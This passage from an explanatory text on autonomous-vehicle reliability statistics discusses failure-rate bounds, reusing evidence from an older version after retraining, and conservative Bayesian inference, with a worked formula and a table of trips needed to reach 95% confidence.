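The bound can be misleading if the car's use changes. Suppose only 30 of those 3,000 trips, or 1%, passed through roadworks. Thirty trips without a failure are consistent with a failure rate in roadworks of up to 9.5%. If 10% of later trips pass through roadworks, failures there could affect almost 1% of all trips, nearly ten times the original bound.

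### Carrying evidence over to a retrained version

Strictly, these calculations start again from zero whenever the developer retrains the system. A company that updates its cars every month may never drive 300 million miles with one version. Ignoring the old version's record would be wasteful, but counting it in full is risky because retraining can break things that used to work.

Suppose the old version failed ten times in 10 million miles, and the new one has failed five times in its first million. The new version's record alone gives an estimate of five failures per million miles, up from one for the old version. Pooling the two records gives 15 failures in 11 million miles, or about 1.4 per million, which hides most of the apparent increase. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) points out that the more data there is on the old system, the longer this kind of error takes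 to correct.

A developer could count each old mile as a tenth of a mile, which would raise the estimate to three failures per million. But the failure records don't show what weight to use. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* recommends estimating how the change affected reliability, which requires expert judgement.

The kind of repair should influence that judgement. If the developer adds an external filter, the model's old record still applies to every input the filter leaves alone. The record deserves less weight if the developer retrains the model.

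Conservative Bayesian inference is a more formal way to use such judgements. Ordinary Bayesian methods start with a prior, which specifies how likely each possible failure rate is, and update it as results come in. Engineers can seldom justify a full prior, and may be able to defend only one statement, such as that they are 80% confident the new version fails on no more than one trip in 10,000. Many priors fit that statement, and the conservative method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim the engineers want to make.

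If the claim is that the car fails on no more than one trip in 1,000, the worst prior puts 80% of the probability at exactly one in 10,000 and the other 20% just above one in 1,000. After *n* trips without a failure, confidence in the claim is at least

0.8 × 0.9999^n / (0.8 × 0.9999^n + 0.2 × 0.999^n)

This reaches 95% after about 1,730 trips. The number needed depends heavily on the engineers' initial confidence.

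| Initial confidence that the new version fails on no more than one trip in 10,000 | Trips without a failure needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |

The simple bound, which uses no earlier evidence, needs about 3,000 trips. Evidence from before the road test can therefore save a lot of testing, but only if it is strong.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how assessors use this approach when evidence suggests that a replacement system is "no worse" than the old one. Suppose a very long record shows that the old car fails less than once in 10,000 trips, and engineers are 80% confident that the new version is no worse. Regression tests and silent comparisons of the two versions can raise that 80%, but more miles with the old version can't, because they provide no evidence about what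 retraining changed.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) warns that the method is conservative only relative to the statement it starts from. If engineers claim 90% confidence when the evidence justifies only 50%, they will stop after 830 trips when they need 3,270. An engineer examining Waymo's August 2025 release might have been very confident that it was no worse around school buses, because the fault appeared only when two features interacted.
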